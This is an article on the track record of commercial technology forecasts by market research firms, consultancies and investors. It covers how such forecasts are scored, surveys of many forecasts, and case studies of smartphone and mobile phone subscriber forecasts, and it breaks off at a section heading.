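# The track record of business and investor forecasts of technological disruption

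## Who makes commercial technology forecasts and how they are scored

Commercial technology forecasts are predictions about new technologies made by market research firms, consultancies, banks, companies and investors. In the strict sense, a commercial forecast includes a date or quantity that someone can later check, such as 1.1 billion smartphones sold in 2015. Managers use these forecasts to decide what to build and buy, and journalists and governments repeat them. Forecasters made such predictions about the mobile phone, the internet and biotechnology, and now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). Some newer forecasts concern advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do, including research. Many of the older forecasts can now be compared with events, which provides one source of evidence on how far to trust the newer ones. The comparison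 requires care because forecasters predict different kinds of things, and the same forecast can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### The forecasters

Market research firms sell forecasts directly. Gartner, an American firm, had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Of this, $5.1 billion came from its Insights business, which sells research and advice to more than 13,000 organisations, including both buyers and sellers of technology. A standard Gartner market forecast contains two years of history and five years of projections, with the assumptions behind them. Clients use it to check their own forecasts and business plans. Gartner's competitors include IDC and Forrester. IDC tracks more than 120 technology markets and 4,000 vendors, according to its *US Data Tracker Product Overview 2023*. It also publishes sets of ten predictions for the next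 five years and charts that sort emerging technologies by impact and date of peak adoption, according to its *Research methodologies*.

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it refers to. Five years is a common horizon for commercial technology forecasts, so their track record is limited evidence of how accurate twenty-year forecasts are.

Consultancies like McKinsey tend to publish broad estimates, such as how much a technology will add to the output of an industry or country. Companies forecast their own markets when they address shareholders or justify a new factory. They know their costs and orders better than outsiders do, but they also have a reason to be optimistic because they are selling a product.

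Stock analysts at banks and brokers forecast the revenue and profit of individual companies. The average of their published figures is the consensus estimate. For the last quarter of 2025, analysts expected Gartner to earn $3.20 a share. It earned $3.36, about 5% more, on revenue that matched their estimate of $1.75 billion, according to Barchart's *Gartner's (NYSE:IT) Q4 CY2025 Earnings Results*.

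Investors seldom write their forecasts down, but the prices they pay imply them. Suppose a fund buys a company for $10 billion and wants a return of 10% a year. If the company pays no dividends, it has to be worth about $26 billion after ten years. If mature companies in its industry sell for 20 times their annual profit, it will have to be earning about $1.3 billion a year by then. In effect the fund has forecast that profit, though only as an average over possible outcomes. It may think failure is the most likely result and be paying for a small chance of something much larger, so one bankruptcy is weak evidence that the price was wrong.

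### What a forecast claims

Forecasters often make several kinds of claim in one press release. They may predict a direction (people will buy more smartphones), a date (sales will pass a billion by 2015), the size of a market, the firm or product that will win it, or the effect on the whole economy. A forecaster can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

In April 2011, for example, Gartner forecast sales of 468 million smartphones in 2011 and 1.1 billion in 2015, according to the news report *Android smartphone share to rise, prices to fall* (2011). Gartner also forecast each operating system's share of the 2015 market, in a table that Mobile World Live reproduced: 48.8% for Google's Android, 19.5% for Microsoft and 17.2% for Apple.

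Gartner's forecast was right about the direction of smartphone sales and nearly right about the date, since sales passed a billion in 2014, reaching 1.24 billion (Gartner, 2015). It underestimated the size of the market, as sales reached 1.42 billion in 2015 (Gartner, 2016). Its predictions of the winners had mixed results. Android came first, but with a far larger share than Gartner expected (80.7% already in 2014). Apple's 15.9% share in 2015 was close to the forecast. Microsoft, which Gartner expected to come second, had 1.7% of the market in the third quarter of 2015, according to figures Gartner (2015) released that November.

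A phone component supplier that used this forecast to plan capacity would have done tolerably well, but a phone maker that chose Windows because of it would have ended up with almost no market. One likely reason for the difference is that total sales depend on hundreds of millions of buyers, whose individual quirks mostly cancel out, while the winner depends on competition among a few firms, which a single product or partnership can decide.

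Claims about a technology's effect on the whole economy are the hardest to check. Analysts can count phones, but measuring how phones changed a country's output requires knowing what output would have been without them. Economists have to estimate that even after the forecast date has passed, and their estimates differ.

### Measures of size and timing

The outcome ratio is the actual figure divided by the forecast figure. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low, and a ratio below 1 means it was too high. Gartner's forecast of the 2015 total has an outcome ratio of 1.29, and its forecast of Microsoft's share has a ratio of about 0.09, based on the third-quarter figure. The timing error is the year the predicted event happened minus the forecast year, so a positive number means the event came late. Annual smartphone sales reached one billion a year earlier than forecast, which is a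 timing error of −1.

In a hypothetical case, a firm forecasts in 2000 that a market worth $5 million a year will reach $100 million by 2010. The market is worth $25 million in 2010 and doesn't reach $100 million until 2016. The outcome ratio is 0.25 and the timing error is six years.

Firms often express such a forecast as a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly growth that would lead from the starting figure to the final one. For a rise from A to B over n years, the formula is (B/A)^(1/n) − 1. The firm in the example forecast growth of 34.9% a year, and the market grew by 17.5% a year. The forecast rate was twice the actual rate, but over ten years that gap compounds to a fourfold difference in market size, so a reader who sees only the growth rates will underestimate the error.

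Whether the forecast counts as wrong depends on how much lateness the scorer allows. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, counted a dated forecast as correct if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. The example has a ten-year horizon, so the window runs from 2007 to 2013, and the forecast fails.

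This rule is more lenient for longer horizons. It allows an error of a year and a half either way on a five-year forecast and nine years either way on a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated how often a blind guess would succeed, assuming an event was equally likely in any year of a 59-year span. The success rate was about 12% for a ten-year forecast, 32% for a thirty-year forecast, and 21% averaged over horizons from one to 36 years. Mullins acknowledged that the 30% tolerance is subjective, and a 50% tolerance would raise the average for blind guesses to 33%. An event that has never happened counts as a failure under the rule but has no timing error, so an average of timing errors can leave out the worst misses.

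A plain average of outcome ratios can also mislead. If one forecast was four times too high (a ratio of 0.25) and another was four times too low (a ratio of 4), the average is 2.125, which suggests that the forecasts were too low by about half, although the errors were equal and opposite. The logarithms of the two ratios are −1.39 and +1.39, and their average is zero, which correctly shows no overall bias.

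Percentage errors are lopsided in the same way. Morley, Brito and Welling point out in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (2018) that a forecast of 1,000 is 100% off if the actual figure is 500, but a forecast of 500 is only 50% off if the actual figure is 1,000. For quantities that cannot fall below zero, a low forecast can be off by at most 100%, while a high one has no such limit. Tofallis argues in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* (2015) that a business that picks its forecasting method by average percentage error will therefore tend to pick one that predicts too little. Both works recommend the logarithm of the ratio instead. They divide the forecast by the actual figure rather than the other way round, which affects only the sign.

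The logarithm is undefined when the actual figure is zero, as it is for a product that never reaches the market. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with predictions of how many students complete a programme, where 209 of 608 yearly counts were zero, and adds one to both the predicted and actual numbers before dividing. That is reasonable for students, but for markets the result depends on the unit. A forecast $100 million market that never appears scores −18 in dollars and −0.1 in billions of dollars. It is safer to report such cases separately.

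### Comparison with a simple rule

A forecast can score well because the question was easy, so forecasting researchers compare it with a naive benchmark. This is a simple rule, such as "growth continues at last year's rate", that the forecast must beat to be worth having. If the invented market had grown by 20% in the year before the forecast, this rule would have given $31 million for 2010. Its outcome ratio would have been 0.81, against 0.25 for the firm, so the rule would have been more accurate.

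Simple rules can also be hard to beat on real data. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, describes a test by Schnaars of six extrapolation methods on 98 annual series of consumer product sales, with forecasts up to five years ahead. Assuming no change was as accurate as any of the other five methods.

Gartner's forecast of 1.1 billion smartphone sales in 2015 was closer to the true number than two simple extrapolations would have been. Gartner expected sales to grow by 57.7% in 2011, to 468 million. Continued growth at that rate would have given 2.9 billion sales in 2015, about twice the true number, while no growth after 2011 would have given a third of it.

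The simplest rule for yes-or-no predictions is to always forecast the more common outcome. Armstrong uses the 1884 tornado forecasts of J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant, as an example. Finley was right in 917 of 934 cases, or 98.2%. Had he always forecast "no tornado", he would have been right in 98.5%. But he correctly predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes, and the simple rule would have missed them all. Technological upheavals are also rare, so a forecaster who dismisses every new device may have an excellent average and still have missed the mobile phone. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide for anyone mainly worried about rare, large changes.

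### Traps in scoring

Vaguely worded forecasts are hard to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that commissioned the Bryce study, compares clear and unclear forecasts. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to judge. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder, because nobody specified how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Mullins tried to reduce this problem by giving vague terms fixed meanings. "Soon" meant one to five years, "significant" meant more than 15%, and a statement that something "may" or "could" happen did not count as a forecast. These definitions make scoring more consistent, but they sometimes give words a meaning the forecaster did not intend.

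Conditions make forecasts similarly hard to score. In June 2011 IDC also expected Windows Phone to rank second in 2015, with more than 20% of the market, "assuming that Nokia's transition to Windows Phone goes smoothly", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). Microsoft's plans depended on Nokia, a Finnish phone maker. If the transition did not go smoothly, the forecast was strictly speaking void, and IDC could say it had never been wrong. But a client who had acted on it would have lost the same money, so it makes more sense to count the forecast as a miss when deciding how far to rely on others like it.

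Definitions also change between the forecast and the outcome. Research firms maintain long documents that define each market, and they revise them. IDC's definitions for one class of office terminal, for example, include a section on changes for 2025. In the invented example, suppose that by 2010 the firm has begun to count accessories and repairs, which raise the market from $25 million to $60 million. The outcome ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.6 even though nothing more was sold. According to Mobile World Live, Gartner's 2011 forecast defined its market by "open" operating systems, those whose makers release programming tools to outside developers. Gartner's later counts were of smartphones. Scoring the forecast against those counts requires assuming that the two groups overlapped almost entirely, which they probably did.

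Mergers also complicate forecasts of winning firms. Gartner included Motorola's phones in Lenovo's 2015 sales, so a prediction about Lenovo made before it bought Motorola would refer to a different company. Outsiders often have to rely on the forecasting firm's own figures for the outcome, because nobody else has counted the same thing. Over longer periods, the categories used in a forecast may disappear. Mullins had to judge old forecasts about Yugoslavia and about gross national product, a measure that had fallen out of use.

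Selection bias distorts the track record because the forecasts people remember or can find are not typical of all that were made. People who recall the 2011 smartphone forecasts today are more likely to remember the one for Microsoft than the nearly correct one for Apple. The bias can make forecasting look better or worse than it is. Open Philanthropy observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly.

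Selective memory can greatly distort a base rate, which is how often, or by how much, past forecasts of a given kind have been wrong. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class. Suppose that 20 out of 100 forecasts go badly wrong, and that people remember all of these but only one in five of the rest. They will remember 36 forecasts, 20 of them bad, and will estimate the rate of bad failure at 56% when it is really 20%. Collecting more examples in the same way will not correct the estimate. It helps to choose the documents first, extract every checkable forecast from them, and only then look up what happened.

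## Studies that score many forecasts at once

Several researchers have collected old forecasts and counted how many came true. Their results range from about one in seven to more than three in four. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they counted and how strictly they scored it. Few of them looked at commercial forecasters in particular.

### Forecasts of new markets

The collection closest to this subject is *Megamistakes* (1989), by Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College in New York. Schnaars surveyed dozens of studies and articles about future technologies and markets from magazines such as Business Week, companies such as the engineering firm TRW, and the futurist Herman Kahn. About 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Most of the others missed by a wide margin. In 1972,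 for example, moving sidewalks were forecast to be a $6 billion business for the tyre company Goodyear in the 1980s.

Excerpts in *Quote dump for Megamistakes* describe other cases, including AT&T's picture telephone. Forecasters expected 100,000 to be in use by 1975. In 1969 the Institute for the Future, a research organisation working for AT&T, expected 3 million by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion. Hardly anyone bought the service. Schnaars blames this partly on the price, but mainly on callers having little need to see each other. In 1984 analysts expected the market for "computerphones", a computer and telephone in one machine, to reach $1 billion a year within a few years. Business buyers saw no need for one, and the market never appeared. Schnaars's general complaint is that forecasters were fascinated by a technology and didn't ask who would buy it, why and at what price.

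Some of his failures were late rather than wrong. In 1968, when businesses used only 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, one executive predicted sales of 500,000 units within a few years. Sales were still only about 300,000 in 1987, but they were growing very fast. A company that built a factory in 1968 would still have lost its money, so investors can reasonably count the forecast as a failure, though a historian might judge it less harshly.

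The 20% figure probably makes commercial forecasting look worse than it is. Magazines prefer exciting predictions to dull ones, and Schnaars concentrated on products that hardly anyone had yet bought, so his collection would have included few routine forecasts, such as those of next year's printer sales.

### Dated forecasts of technology

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. The researchers scored dates by the same 30% rule as Mullins. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more.

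The drop is worse than it looks, because the rule is more lenient at longer horizons. By Mullins's method, a blind guess would pass about 7% of the time at five years, 12% at ten and 17% at fifteen. The shorter forecasts therefore did at least three times as well as guessing, but the longer ones did no better.

In 2018 Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 study, published results that seemed to differ from that study's. The new study collected 761 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents. Mullins was able to check 435 of them, and 152 (35%) were correct. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer horizons, and Mullins concluded that no horizon was more accurate than another. But random guesses would have been right far more often at the longest horizons than at ten years, succeeding about 31% of the time, on average, at 21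 to 36 years. Compared with guessing, the ten-year forecasts were much better than the longest ones. The comparison is rough, since many of the forecasts were about quantities such as population, for which even an amateur could do better than guess at random.

Mullins also compared forecasting methods and found that forecasts that continued a measured trend were right 48% of the time, those from models 38%, those from scenarios 30% and those from expert opinion 16%. The gap between measured trends and expert opinion is too large to be chance, but it may have more to do with the documents the forecasts came from than with the methods. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One of its odd predictions was that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka dated from 1942, so the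 researchers had to assume that they were misreading the forecast.

The study's claim that every method beat guessing is too strong. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than a blind guess and, when it was not, concluded that it was better. Scenarios, models and trends beat guessing by enough to support that conclusion anyway. Expert forecasts, with a few outliers removed, scored 17% against 21% for guessing, which doesn't support it.

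Two documents from NASA also raised the overall score. Of their 65 forecasts, 34 (52%) were successful, compared with about 32% of the forecasts in the other documents. NASA may have been good at forecasting, but it also decided which space technologies to fund, and most forecasters have no such influence over the outcome.

Forecasts about the economy did worst, with under a fifth correct, compared with 37% for technology. This is a reason for caution about market forecasts, which depend on incomes and prices as well as on whether the technology works. But the study offers little direct evidence about commercial forecasters, because governments and international bodies wrote most of the documents. Mullins classed only one of the 16, *The Year 2000* (1967), as the work of a strategic analysis firm. Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research institute, wrote it, and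 12 of its 32 forecasts were correct.

### Scores from panels of experts

Kahn and Wiener's book also lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed the list with a panel of technologists and futurists. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, which roughly agrees with Mullins's 12 out of 32. But about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields.

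Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much higher figure for military technology. They took 81 predictions, most of them for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A prediction counted as fully true if some technologically developed country had a tested prototype, had put the system on sale or was using it, even experimentally. Partly correct predictions earned partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

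That figure depends heavily on how the two authors scored the predictions. It rose to 81% when they counted every prediction that earned at least half credit as correct, and to 89% when they counted any prediction that had pointed to an active and promising line of research. The last measure may suit a research manager, but it would count many failed product forecasts as successes.

Kott and Perconti cite another high score, from a thirty-year study. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirteen predictions, or 72%, were right. But random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right, and it would do far worse at naming the year in which something happens.

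### Market researchers and business magazines

In 1997, Gartner staff reviewed 400 of the company's own forecasts from 1992, called "strategic planning assumptions", and judged 71% of them accurate, according to Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?*. Accuracy was highest for computer platforms and operating systems (73%) and lowest for business applications and their development (68%).

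This score is valuable because the sample is large enough to cover a market research firm's ordinary forecasts, not just its famous hits and misses. But Gartner, which sells forecasts, did the judging. Many of the predictions were probably also about products that clients already owned, where little tends to change from one year to the next.

Computerworld's reporters compared older briefings by Gartner, IDC and a smaller rival, Meta Group, with the state of the industry in 1998. They thought the firms were good at predicting broad trends, especially in established areas such as mainframes and storage, but weaker on detail. In 1991 Gartner predicted that most leading programming tools of one kind would support object-oriented methods, a newer way of organising software, by 1994. Most didn't until 1998, four years later than predicted.

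The market forecasts in the article could be far off even at short horizons. In 1996 IDC expected world semiconductor sales to reach $300 billion in two years. They came to about $125 billion, an outcome ratio of 0.42. IDC also expected shipments of NetWare, Novell's server software, to grow by 25% in 1997, but they fell by 9.4%. IDC correctly predicted that Microsoft's rival system would gain ground but badly underestimated how fast.

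Schnaars and Mohr (1988), in *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey*, examined one-year-ahead forecasts for existing industries. The magazine correctly predicted an industry's general direction in 80% of cases, but most industries grow in most years, so someone who always predicted growth might have come close to that rate. The specific forecasts are better evidence of skill, because on average they were more accurate than a naive benchmark in all five industries studied.

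The same magazine's experts had less success with the stock market. They did not beat a rule that simply predicted the market's long-term average gain for the next year, according to CXO Advisory, a service that tests investment advice. Share prices are harder to predict than industry output because they already reflect much of what the experts know. Output changes slowly, and orders and building plans give early signs of where it is heading.

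| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaars's *Megamistakes*, according to The Christian Science Monitor | New products and markets | Varied | The author | About 20% accurate |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | Up to 10 years; 11 or more | Outside researchers | About 38%; 14% |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | 10 years or more | Outside researchers | 35% |
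| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Expert panel | Under 50%; about 80% in computing and communication |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20 to 30 years | Army scientists | 76%, with partial credit |
| Gartner, according to Computerworld | 400 planning assumptions | Up to 5 years | Gartner | 71% |
| Schnaars and Mohr | Business Week industry outlooks | 1 year | Outside researchers | 80% right on direction |

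### Why the scores differ

Forecast horizon explains part of the spread, but not why the Army scientists Kott and Perconti gave 76% to predictions 20 to 30 years ahead while Fye and colleagues passed only 14% of forecasts for eleven years or more. Different scoring rules account for much of this gap. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as true because they accepted anything that existed by 2020. It would fail under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, which would require the weapon to appear between 2013 and 2027.

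The two rules also test different claims. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed and worked, and deliberately ignored how many people used it. By their standard the picture telephone was a success, because AT&T built it and the chemical company Union Carbide loved it when it tried it. Schnaars called it a stunning failure because almost nobody bought it. Schnaars's test is more useful for deciding whether to believe a market forecast.

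The novelty of the markets is probably the main reason for the gap between Schnaars's 20% and Gartner's 71%, though self-scoring must account for some of it. Forecasters in an existing industry know current sales and only have to predict the change, while a new product has no sales history and nobody yet knows whether customers want it.

Vague wording can raise scores too, and scorers handled it differently. Mullins left out statements that used "may" or "could", while Kott and Perconti turned them into plain predictions, so that a weapon that might be possible if research went well became one that would exist. This was harsher on the forecasters, but the Army scientists then had to decide what brief descriptions from the 1990s had meant, and they could be generous in doing so. Market research firms also made forecasts that were hard to fault. In 1996 Gartner warned that more than half the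 vendors in the market would close or be bought within five years, which was little help to a customer who needed to know which ones. Computerworld's reporters found many of the old briefings so carefully worded that they struggled to call them right or wrong.

Who scores the forecasts probably affects the results too, but none of these researchers measured how much by giving the same forecasts to friendly and hostile judges. Gartner had an obvious interest in a good result. The Army scientists had no product to sell, but they had worked for 20 to 30 years in the field whose forecasts they judged. Schnaars was writing a book against technological optimism.

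Forecasters may also have improved since the 1960s, though the older evidence is discouraging. In 1978, William Ascher reviewed past forecasts of population, technology and other trends. His review, cited in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987), suggested that large errors were common and that accuracy had improved little over the preceding few decades.

These success rates all leave out technologies that forecasters failed to mention. IDC's printed papers for a 1996 conference did not mention Linux, a free operating system that rose from seventh to fourth place in its market between 1996 and 1997. Such an omission cannot lower a firm's score because there is no forecast to mark wrong. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same gap in their own study and consider a missed technology just as serious as a false prediction. Even fair scores are therefore too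 flattering for a buyer of forecasts who mainly fears surprises.

### Computing as an exception

Researchers who used very different scoring rules agree that forecasts about computing did better than others. Albright's figure for them was 80%. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, though they could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Schnaars thought most forecasts of growth markets were grossly optimistic, but he made an exception for computers, where even boastful predictions had come true until a slowdown in the mid-1980s.

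Albright's explanation is that computing had already been getting steadily more capable and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue. Schnaars likewise argues that fast progress in one direction is easier to forecast than small, erratic changes, because consistency matters more than speed. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, an essay from 2014, adds that computing was useful to almost every industry, so its progress did not depend on whether consumers liked one particular product, as the picture telephone's did.

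These findings overlap a little, since Schnaars and Albright both drew on Kahn and Wiener's book. They also apply much more to computing as a whole than to individual products. The computerphone was a computing product, as were the programming tools and server software that Gartner and IDC misjudged. An investor in 1984 could have correctly predicted that computers would become cheaper and more common and still have lost everything on computerphones.

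### Amara's law

According to a popular saying known as Amara's law, people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future. If it held for dated forecasts, events would tend to come later than short-range forecasters expected and earlier than long-range ones did.

Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts and saw no pattern between timing errors and how far ahead the forecasts looked. The 236 events with known dates in that analysis happened an average of about a year earlier than forecast. The average error, early or late, was about six years.

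But these averages leave out nearly 190 of the forecasts in Mullins's analysis, which had no timing error to average. Some described conditions or quantities that turned out differently, and others predicted things that had not arrived. Counting the second group as late would make the forecasters look more optimistic. For example, among the expert forecasts, nearly all from RAND, the 19 that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted on average, which suggests excessive caution, but twice as many had not come true.

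Individual products fit the first half of the saying better. The 2014 essay on *Megamistakes* points out that several of the failures Schnaars listed, including the picture telephone and the computerphone, later arrived as smartphones and webcams. *The Future*, a retrospective essay, looks back at a 1989 book, based on interviews with product developers, about some 275 consumer products that were supposed to be on sale by 2000. It finds that the predicted dates were mostly wrong, but almost all the products now exist in some form.

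This is good evidence that developers and forecasters expected products too soon, but weak evidence that they underestimated long-run adoption. The 1969 forecast of 3 million picture telephones was for 1985, so the billion smartphones sold in 2014 do not show that it was too low.

Forecasts about computers even reversed the order that Amara's law describes. *Predicting the market evolution of computers* (Schnaars and Carvalho, 2004) examines published views of the computer's prospects from the mid-1940s to 1964. Experts failed to foresee its importance only before 1950. After that, their expectations rose sharply, and so did sales. Anyone who had marked down short-range forecasts in the 1950s, as Amara's law suggests, would have made them less accurate.

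## Forecasts of mobile phones

Most of the forecasts that Schnaars collected were too high, but the best-known forecast of the mobile phone was far too low. In the early 1980s, by the usual account, AT&T predicted that the United States would have 900,000 cellular subscribers by 2000. AT&T ran most of the country's telephone system at the time and had invented cellular technology, which divides an area into small cells, each with a low-powered transmitter, so that many callers can share the same frequencies. The actual number in 2000 was 97 million, according to *25 Years* (2008), by the trade publication RCR Wireless. The outcome ratio is about 108. The number of subscribers passed 900,000 in 1987, so the timing error is −13 years.

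Others in the industry made similar forecasts. Early in 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of the operator Telephone and Data Systems, predicted more than two million American subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time. An article on the phone forum Esato, apparently from the same year, forecast nearly a million by 1990. The industry reached a million less than four years after its launch in October 1983, according to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999).

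### Who made the 900,000 forecast

Many retellings attribute the forecast to the consultancy McKinsey. According to *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, a 2024 piece in the newsletter So What?, McKinsey forecast 900,000 phones worldwide, and AT&T left the market as a result. In a version by the technology writer Salim Ismail, on the quotation site Quotewise, McKinsey predicted fewer than a million and advised AT&T not to enter the business.

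Older accounts attribute the figure to AT&T itself. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in the mid-1990s, credit it to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. *The Development of Cellular Phones*, an encyclopedia article from about 2000, dates it to 1983. The most detailed account, Covell's company history *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, says that Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, came across the figure in 1981 in a document that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator.

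Such a filing is plausible because, according to RCR Wireless, companies that wanted a cellular licence had to send the FCC boxes of paperwork, including demand forecasts. But none of these accounts reproduces the filing or a McKinsey study, and the dates of 1981 and 1983 conflict unless AT&T used the figure more than once. The evidence suggests that the forecast was AT&T's and covered only the United States. McKinsey may have done the work behind it, but that is unproven, and the worldwide version appears to be a later error.

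The usual conclusion, that AT&T lost the mobile phone business because of a bad forecast, is also doubtful. AT&T gave its cellular licences to the regional Bell telephone companies when it broke up in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. Gregson's *Breaking Ma Bell* reports three competing explanations: AT&T believed the low forecasts, it wanted to strengthen itself for competition elsewhere, or it assumed that the government would not let it keep the licences. A government lawyer on the case recalled that the settlement did not mention cellular. When a reporter asked who would get it, AT&T's executives conferred before answering. One of AT&T's own lawyers remembered that "no one thought there was any future in this cellular stuff". This suggests that expectations were low throughout the company, and the forecast may have reflected them rather than caused them.

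McCaw read the same forecast and drew the opposite conclusion. Licences then cost about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered. The forecast of 900,000 subscribers among some 230 million Americans meant one for every 255 people, so a buyer was paying about $1,150 per expected subscriber, or $2,300 if two operators split the market. According to Sheth and Sisodia, a typical subscriber in 1985 paid $197 a month, or nearly $2,400 a year. Licences therefore looked cheap even on this very low forecast, although a buyer might have to wait until 2000 for all those customers. Covell writes that McCaw used AT&T's data to persuade bankers to accept licences as collateral. By 1989 McCaw was paying $350 per resident for licences in large cities, and in 1994 AT&T bought his company for $11.5 billion.

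### Forecasts of the early 1990s

By 1990 forecasters had several years of sales data, but their forecasts were still far too low. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, Kelly (1996) compared forecasts from the trade press of 1991 and 1992 with the figures for 1995. Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, was speaking to a conference of market forecasters. In the table, GSM is the digital standard that Europe had adopted.

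| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome by 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM subscribers in Europe, 1995 | 1.9 million (BIS Strategic Decisions) | Over 7 million by mid-year |
| Cellular subscribers in Europe, 2000 | 11.5 million (EMCI), 16 million (ETCO), 20 million (PA Consulting) | Over 19 million by mid-year |
| Cellular subscribers worldwide, 2000 | 100 million (Motorola) | Probably over 75 million by year-end |
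| Growth of the cellular market | 15% a year (Economic Services) | 48.8% a year, 1991 to 1995 |

The GSM forecast has an outcome ratio of at least 3.7, at a horizon of only three or four years. By 1995, Europe had already passed two of the three forecasts for 2000 and was about to pass the third. The gap in growth rates produces a similarly large error. Over four years, growth of 15% a year multiplies a market by 1.75, while growth of 48.8% multiplies it by 4.9. A forecaster who started with the correct number of subscribers in 1991 but used the lower rate would have been too low by a factor of 2.8 in 1995.

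Kelly doesn't explain how the forecasts were selected, so his list can't be used to calculate a reliable average error. He wanted to show his colleagues how badly they had done, and a correct forecast would not have helped him make that point. But the three European forecasts came from different firms and were all too low, so the problem wasn't limited to one careless analyst.

### Whether forecasters corrected their error

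When the American mobile phone industry turned ten in late 1993, industry watchers joked about the early forecasts while issuing new ones that were also much too low, according to RCR Wireless. Analysts that year thought the United States could have 25 million subscribers by 1997. It had more than 60 million by early 1999. RCR Wireless calls the new forecasts as bad as the old ones, which is an exaggeration, since they were off by perhaps a factor of two and the old ones by a factor of a hundred. But the new forecasts also covered a much shorter period.

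Kelly also listed five forecasts from 1995 of how many subscribers there would be worldwide in 2000. The ITU later put the number at about 740 million at the end of that year.

| Forecaster in 1995 | Forecast for 2000 | Implied growth a year | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 3.7 |
| MTA-EMCI (excluding some newer networks) | 246 million | 28.3% | 3.0 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 2.8 |
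| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 2.5 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 2.1 |

All five forecasts were too low, by a factor of two or more. The forecasters had raised their forecasts, but they all expected growth to slow sharply from the 48.8% a year of the early 1990s. Instead it sped up to about 56% a year. A naive benchmark, which assumes that growth continues at the old rate, would have given about 580 million subscribers in 2000, up from nearly 80 million in late 1995. That was also too low, but much closer than even Ericsson's forecast.

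Motorola, which made both phones and network equipment, appears in both of Kelly's lists. In the early 1990s it forecast 100 million subscribers for 2000, and in 1995 it forecast 200 million. The actual number was 7.4 times the first forecast and 3.7 times the second. The second forecast was closer only because it had five years to run, compared with about nine for the first. The market outgrew the first forecast by about 25% a year and the second by about 30%.

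The forecasts of the ITU, Kelly's employer, were little better than the rest, although its staff were collecting evidence of past failures. Sheth and Sisodia were more sceptical of the industry's forecasts, and called the widely held expectation of well over 100 million subscribers by 1998 conservative. There were already nearly 80 million subscribers at the end of 1995, so the market would get there with less than a year of growth at its recent pace.

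Forecasts for the United States improved more. In 1995 the consultancy EMCI expected 80 million American users by 2000, including those on a newer type of digital network, according to RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*. The actual number was 97 million, an outcome ratio of 1.2. Gregson's *Lehman Brothers Revises Wireless Growth Estimates for the Positive* reports the investment bank's later forecast that half of Americans would have a subscription by 2002 and 70% by 2007. The share was close to half in 2002. The 2007 forecast was probably somewhat low, since the country had almost 266 million subscribers by October 2008, nearly nine for every ten people.

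Global forecasts probably remained less accurate partly because new countries kept joining the market. Sheth and Sisodia cite an estimate that countries launching cellular service in 1984 had an average income of $14,500 per person, and that those launching in 1998 would have about $600. Sales in rich countries were a poor guide to how many people in poor countries would buy a mobile phone, especially where few fixed lines competed with it.

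### Why the forecasts were too low

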